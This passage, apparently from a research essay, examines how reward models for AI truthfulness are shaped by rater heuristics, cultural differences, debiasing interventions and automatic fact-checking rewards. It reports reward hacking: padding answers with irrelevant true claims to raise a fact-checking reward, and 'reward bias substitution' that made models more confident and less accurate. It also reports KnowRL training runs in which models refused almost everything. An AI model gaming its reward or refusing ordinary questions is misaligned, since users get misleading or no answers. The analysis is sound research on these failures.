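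The second data set, Community Alignment, comes from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) and contains 233,319 comparisons by people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The researchers also surveyed 15,000 people in the same countries, who chose between answers written to express different values. For example, one answer to a user struggling with a loss appeals to the user's faith, while another says that healing takes time. Neither is more accurate, so choosing between them doesn't show what standard of truth a person uses. Every country had many people on each side of both value scales, so nationality is a poor guide even to values.

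Zhang and colleagues also found that when they sampled four answers from a language model in the usual way, 60% to 80% of the sets contained no answer that expressed traditional values, or none that put security first. Raters couldn't show a preference for the missing values. Any study of truthfulness would face the same problem. If every candidate answer sounds equally sure, ratings can't reveal that people in one culture mind hedges more than people in another. Asking the model to write four answers with diverse values gave much better coverage, and developers could ask for different degrees of confidence in the same way.

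So far, individual rewards have brought little benefit. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) reanalysed PRISM and tried to predict held-out choices. Information about the individual improved accuracy by at most 0.13 percentage points, whereas a better model of everyone's pooled ratings improved it by 1.11. Participants differed consistently in how much they cared about features such as length, but a median of six conversations per person was too few to estimate those differences well. Chen and colleagues also cite *PRISM-X* (2026), which brought back 530 participants two years later and found only marginal gains from training on one person's preferences. *PLURAL* (2026), another data set on values, rejects PRISM as a source for country-specific models because PRISM's samples are too small.

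If there is a universal theory, dividing the ratings by country adds noise for no benefit. Suppose 60% of people everywhere prefer an answer. The margin of error is about 3 percentage points with 1,000 comparisons, but about 10 with 100 from one country, so many of the differences between the countries' rewards would be sampling error. If people rely on shortcuts instead, separate rewards don't correct the ones that every group shares. And if one group uses the confidence rule more often, training on that group's own reward will give its members more confident falsehoods than anyone else gets.

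### Removing the cues

If raters rely on heuristics, developers need to keep cues such as confidence and length from affecting the reward. They can start by balancing these cues when collecting ratings, so that the correct answer is confident in half the pairs and hedged in the other half.

Balancing the pairs makes the reward model's weights for confidence and correctness easy to tell apart, but the developer must then remove the weight for confidence and keep the one for correctness. In the previous section's example, the reward model gave confidence slightly more weight than correctness. If the developer only balances the pairs and raters behave as before, those weights stay the same, and the reward model still scores a confident falsehood above a hedged truth.

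Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, adjust a trained reward model to remove the influence of five features of an answer: length, number of paragraphs, bold text, exclamation marks and words repeated from the question. For each feature, they found the neurons (the network's individual units) whose activity followed it most closely. Whenever the reward model scores an answer, they set each of those neurons to its median activity over 500 examples. The method is meant to estimate what the score would be if the answers were alike in these five features, and it alters fewer than 2% of the neurons.

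In one example, a long, neatly formatted answer explains autumn leaves with an invented "autumn hormone", and a short answer explains them correctly. The reward model FsfairX scored the false answer slightly higher, at −3.03 against −3.05. After the intervention, the correct answer scored higher, at −3.06 against −3.13.

Shinoda and colleagues tested whether this makes language models more truthful. They used two reward models to pick the best and worst of five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, then trained two language models on those picks. The table shows scores on TruthfulQA, a test made up of questions that some people answer wrongly because of common false beliefs.

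| Language model | Reward model | Without intervention | With intervention | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | GRM | 58.50 | 59.50 | +1.00 |
| Llama 3 8B | FsfairX | 59.21 | 58.89 | −0.32 |
| Gemma 2 9B | GRM | 62.78 | 63.06 | +0.28 |
| Gemma 2 9B | FsfairX | 59.99 | 60.39 | +0.40 |

The researchers conclude that the intervention improves truthfulness, but the changes average a third of a point, and they report no margins of error. The intervention also hardly changed FsfairX's habits. It picked the longer answer in 63.2% of pairs before and 63.4% after, so a weaker preference for length can't explain the gain of 0.40. The five features did not include confidence, which matters most for truthfulness.

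### How correcting one bias can strengthen another

In the same study, Shinoda and colleagues also tested a simpler correction, which subtracts points for length. When they applied it to GRM and trained Gemma on the results, Gemma's answers became shorter, but the average number of exclamation marks rose from 0.50 to 0.66. Lamparth and colleagues call this kind of side effect reward bias substitution.

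Suppose a reward model gives 1 point for a long answer and 1 point for a confident one. A language model mostly writes long, hedged answers and short, confident ones, in equal numbers. Both kinds score 1 point, so training doesn't favour either. The developer then notices the preference for length and removes it, so long, hedged answers score 0 while short, confident ones still score 1. The table applies the previous section's formula for the last step of training, with β set to 2.

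| Answer | Reward before correction | Share after training | Reward after correction | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, hedged | 1 | 50% | 0 | 12% |
| Short, confident | 1 | 50% | 1 | 88% |

The reward for confidence hasn't changed, but confident answers have become far more common. The reward model's earlier preference for length had kept caveats in, because they make answers longer. A developer who tests the corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers will see only that it no longer favours length. The harm appears in the new answers the language model learns to write.

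Lamparth and colleagues observed this pattern when they trained a small Llama model with a penalty for length. Between no penalty and the strongest one, average answer length fell from 204 to 170 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open general-knowledge questions, fell from 56% to 41%, while accuracy on a multiple-choice test stayed the same. Training without the penalty did not raise confidence or lower accuracy, so the penalty was responsible. It is less clear that the change in confidence explains the loss of accuracy, because a rise of 0.04 is small compared with a fall of 15 percentage points, and shorter answers may have left the model less room to work towards an answer.

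They also prove that no score from a fixed set of test answers can reliably distinguish a successful correction from a substitution or an overcorrection, even if the tester knows each answer's true value. Developers need to run the training, or at least use the corrected reward to select new answers, and then measure the accuracy, length, confidence and sycophancy of the resulting answers. None of the 30 published corrections that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed had enough evidence to show that it worked. Shinoda and colleagues did check their trained models' answers for all five features they had targeted, but they would not have detected a shift towards confidence or flattery.

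Removing cues can also do harm if the heuristics model is wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence*, hedges were a weak but real sign of error, so a reward that ignores them discards evidence of error. And if a culture's theory holds that a truthful speaker should admit doubt, removing the effect of hedges from the reward also removes that culture's standard.

### Asking raters a narrower question

Defenders of a universal theory can blame bad ratings on the task. People may know what truth is but fail to apply that knowledge when they have to judge ten claims, the tone and the layout all at once. These defenders would therefore have raters judge one claim at a time, give them sources, and ask separately whether an answer is accurate and whether it is well written.

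Wording alone can change the verdict, as the six questions about Maria's answer showed. Judging claims one at a time also keeps raters from excusing one error because the rest of the text is right. The company then has to decide openly how many errors an answer may contain, instead of leaving that to each rater.

Raters still disagree when they judge single claims, however. For *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026), two team members independently labelled 300 claims from AI answers. They agreed on 78%, and both thought that 24 of the items weren't claims. If their agreement on one claim were independent of the next, they would agree about every claim in only 8% of ten-claim answers. Rating single claims lets a company see exactly where its raters disagree and ask them why.

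Sources affect verdicts too. Amatya and colleagues used an automatic checker to compare claims in biographies with web search results, then with the person's Wikipedia article. The article supported only about two fifths of the claims that the web search had supported. A human rater who had only the article would probably reject many of those claims too. A company that gives raters their sources therefore also decides what counts as enough evidence, and people who want experts would choose different sources from people who want unpopular views.

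Adding a second question may not be enough to separate accuracy from style. PRISM's participants rated how factual and how well written an answer was, but only after they had chosen it. Chen and colleagues cite older research in which people's overall impressions influenced their ratings of specific qualities. Asking about accuracy before raters choose, or giving the two questions to different people, would reduce this risk.

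Asking raters a narrower question helps much less if they rely on heuristics. A rater who can't check where the capital of Vanuatu is will still be tempted to trust an answer that includes "I'm sure", even if she is rating only that claim. If cultures have different theories of truth, a precise definition of "accurate" produces agreement by requiring some raters to set their own theory aside.

### Rewards from automatic fact-checking

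A company that trusts neither the raters nor the questions can let software check the facts. This presupposes a standard of truth that doesn't depend on lay judgement. A program typically splits an answer into claims, searches for evidence on each and counts how many the evidence supports. FactGRPO, one of five methods that Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce, uses this reward:

reward = S/(1 + T) + λ₁·log(1 + S) + λ₂·J

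Here *T* is the number of claims, *S* is the number the evidence supports, and *J* is a language model's judgement of whether the answer is relevant. The two λ's weight detail and relevance, and λ₁ is zero in the published settings.

Even then, padding an answer with true but irrelevant claims can raise its reward. An answer with four supported claims out of five gets 4/6, or 0.67, from the main term. Adding five true but irrelevant claims raises this to 9/11, or 0.82, without answering the user's question any better. The relevance term should in principle prevent this, but Amatya and colleagues found that it contributed little and that the reward rose with the number of irrelevant claims.

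They trained the same language model, Llama 3.1 8B, with all five methods. The table compares the results with the untrained model.

| Method | What its reward favours | Correct on TruthfulQA | Claims per biography | Average share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 41.6% | 27.6 | 35% |
| FLAME | Answers with a high share of supported claims | 42.4% | 23.5 | 34% |
| FactAlign | Supported claims, also sentence by sentence | 43.5% | 27.1 | 34% |
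| KnowRL | Correct short answers, or declining to answer | 40.3% | 29.8 | 28% |
| FactGRPO | Supported claims, with reasoning beforehand | 23.1% | 25.4 | 34% |
| FAITH | Short answers that match a reference | 17.0% | 0.6 | 37% |

No method substantially improved on the untrained model. FAITH had the highest share of supported claims only because its biographies were barely longer than one word. FactGRPO had a small, statistically significant gain on one score that combined accuracy with detail, but it lost 18 points on TruthfulQA.

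The evidence that FactGRPO learned to exploit irrelevant claims is weaker than the paper suggests. About 36% of its biographies contained such claims, but so did 36% to 46% of those from the other models that answered at length. FactGRPO also made fewer claims than the untrained model. The reward is still flawed, and a model might learn to exploit it with longer training, since the researchers could run only a tenth of the original training. They also ran each training method only once and used a fairly small model, so their results don't show that fact-checking rewards can't work.

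Unlike a rater who is impressed by confidence, KnowRL's reward gives a model credit for declining to answer. A correct answer earns 2 points, declining earns 1 and a wrong answer loses 1. A model that is right with probability *p* can expect 2p − (1 − p), or 3p − 1, points from answering, which is more than it gets for declining only when *p* is above two thirds. This is a sensible incentive for a model unsure about Vanuatu, but some training runs ended with the model refusing almost everything.

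An automatic checker also applies its own standard, roughly that a claim is true if a web search supports it. On claims where the two human labellers agreed, the checker was right about 97% of those it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, so it rejected many claims that were supported. It would presumably make this mistake most often with claims about places and traditions that the web covers badly. If cultures differ in what they accept as evidence, this standard also favours those that write things down online.

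### Fitting the rater's decision rule

A developer could try to model how raters reach their ratings instead of changing the ratings. The simplest approach estimates how much weight raters give to each cue. Chen and colleagues did this with twelve features of 29,347 answers in PRISM, comparing answers to the same question asked by the same person. Length, formatting and refusals were at least as closely related to ratings as features designed to measure what participants said they cared about.

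Kirk and colleagues found that such cues, including length, lists and refusals, explained only 6% of the variation in people's scores. The models had instructions to keep answers to 50 words or fewer, which limited how much length could matter.

These analyses use one set of weights, as the theory model does. A version for the heuristics model would also estimate which rule a rater is using:

P(A preferred) = π(z)·F + [1 − π(z)]·G

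*F* is the probability that a rater who judges by the facts prefers answer A, *G* is the probability that a rater who judges by style prefers it, and π(z) is the share of raters who judge by the facts in circumstances *z*. For example, *z* could record whether the rater opened a source. The developer would fit the whole formula to the ratings but train the language model only on *F*.

Suppose that 20% of raters go by the facts, and 90% of these choose the correct answer. The other 80% of raters all choose a confident wrong answer. Only 18% of ratings then favour the correct answer, and an ordinary reward model scores it at −1.5 relative to the wrong one. The fitted rule would recover +2.2, the log-odds of 90%. But the same 18% could arise if all raters used one set of weights that put confidence above truth. Without good information about the circumstances, the developer can't use the formula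 to distinguish these cases. If the theory model is right, the developer would be removing part of people's theory after mistaking it for style.

To compare a fitted rule fairly with an ordinary reward model, researchers could hide the facts from one group of raters, fit both to that group's ratings, and test which better predicts the choices of a second group that knows the facts.

### Whether to represent a theory but not a shortcut

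Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale object that training a language model on people's ratings treats deep convictions and passing preferences alike. If a community has a considered view of what makes a speaker truthful, there is a case for giving that view some influence over the AI systems its members use. They could explain the view and would be right to complain if a company replaced it with someone else's. A rater who picked "I'm sure the capital of Vanuatu is Luganville" because it sounded confident would have no such complaint, and would probably change her rating if she learned that the capital is Port Vila.

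This suggests a practical test in which the company gives raters the relevant facts, tells them which cue seems to have influenced them, and asks whether they stand by their choice. It counts the choices they stand by and corrects the rest. Results for the same cue can differ between raters. In PRISM, people who asked for shorter answers in their written feedback also gave length less weight in their ratings, so they would endorse their preference for brevity. A rater who assumed that a long answer was more accurate might not stand by that judgement.

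Kirk and colleagues raise the related question of whether there are limits to "legitimate" feedback, since people may want things that harm others, or that harm themselves because they lack information. They recommend being open about individual disagreements before combining ratings. That would at least let outsiders see which ratings a company had set aside as mistakes.

The problem is that the test needs its own standard. Somebody has to choose which facts to show the rater, how long she should think and whether her second answer is better than her first. She might change her answer only because the company seems to expect it. Another rater might defend the shortcut by saying that people who sound sure usually know what they are talking about, which would turn the shortcut into a small theory. Gerken faced the same problem when he called some everyday judgements biased.

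The choice of standard hardly matters for the capital of Vanuatu, because people on every side of the dispute would accept the atlas. It matters more when people disagree about evidence. Suppose that in a rater's culture, people treat a community's acceptance of a belief as a reason to hold it, which is one reading of the answers about Charles and the rock. Showing her a scientific study and asking her to reconsider assumes that the study should outweigh the community's acceptance, and the two theories differ on whether it should.
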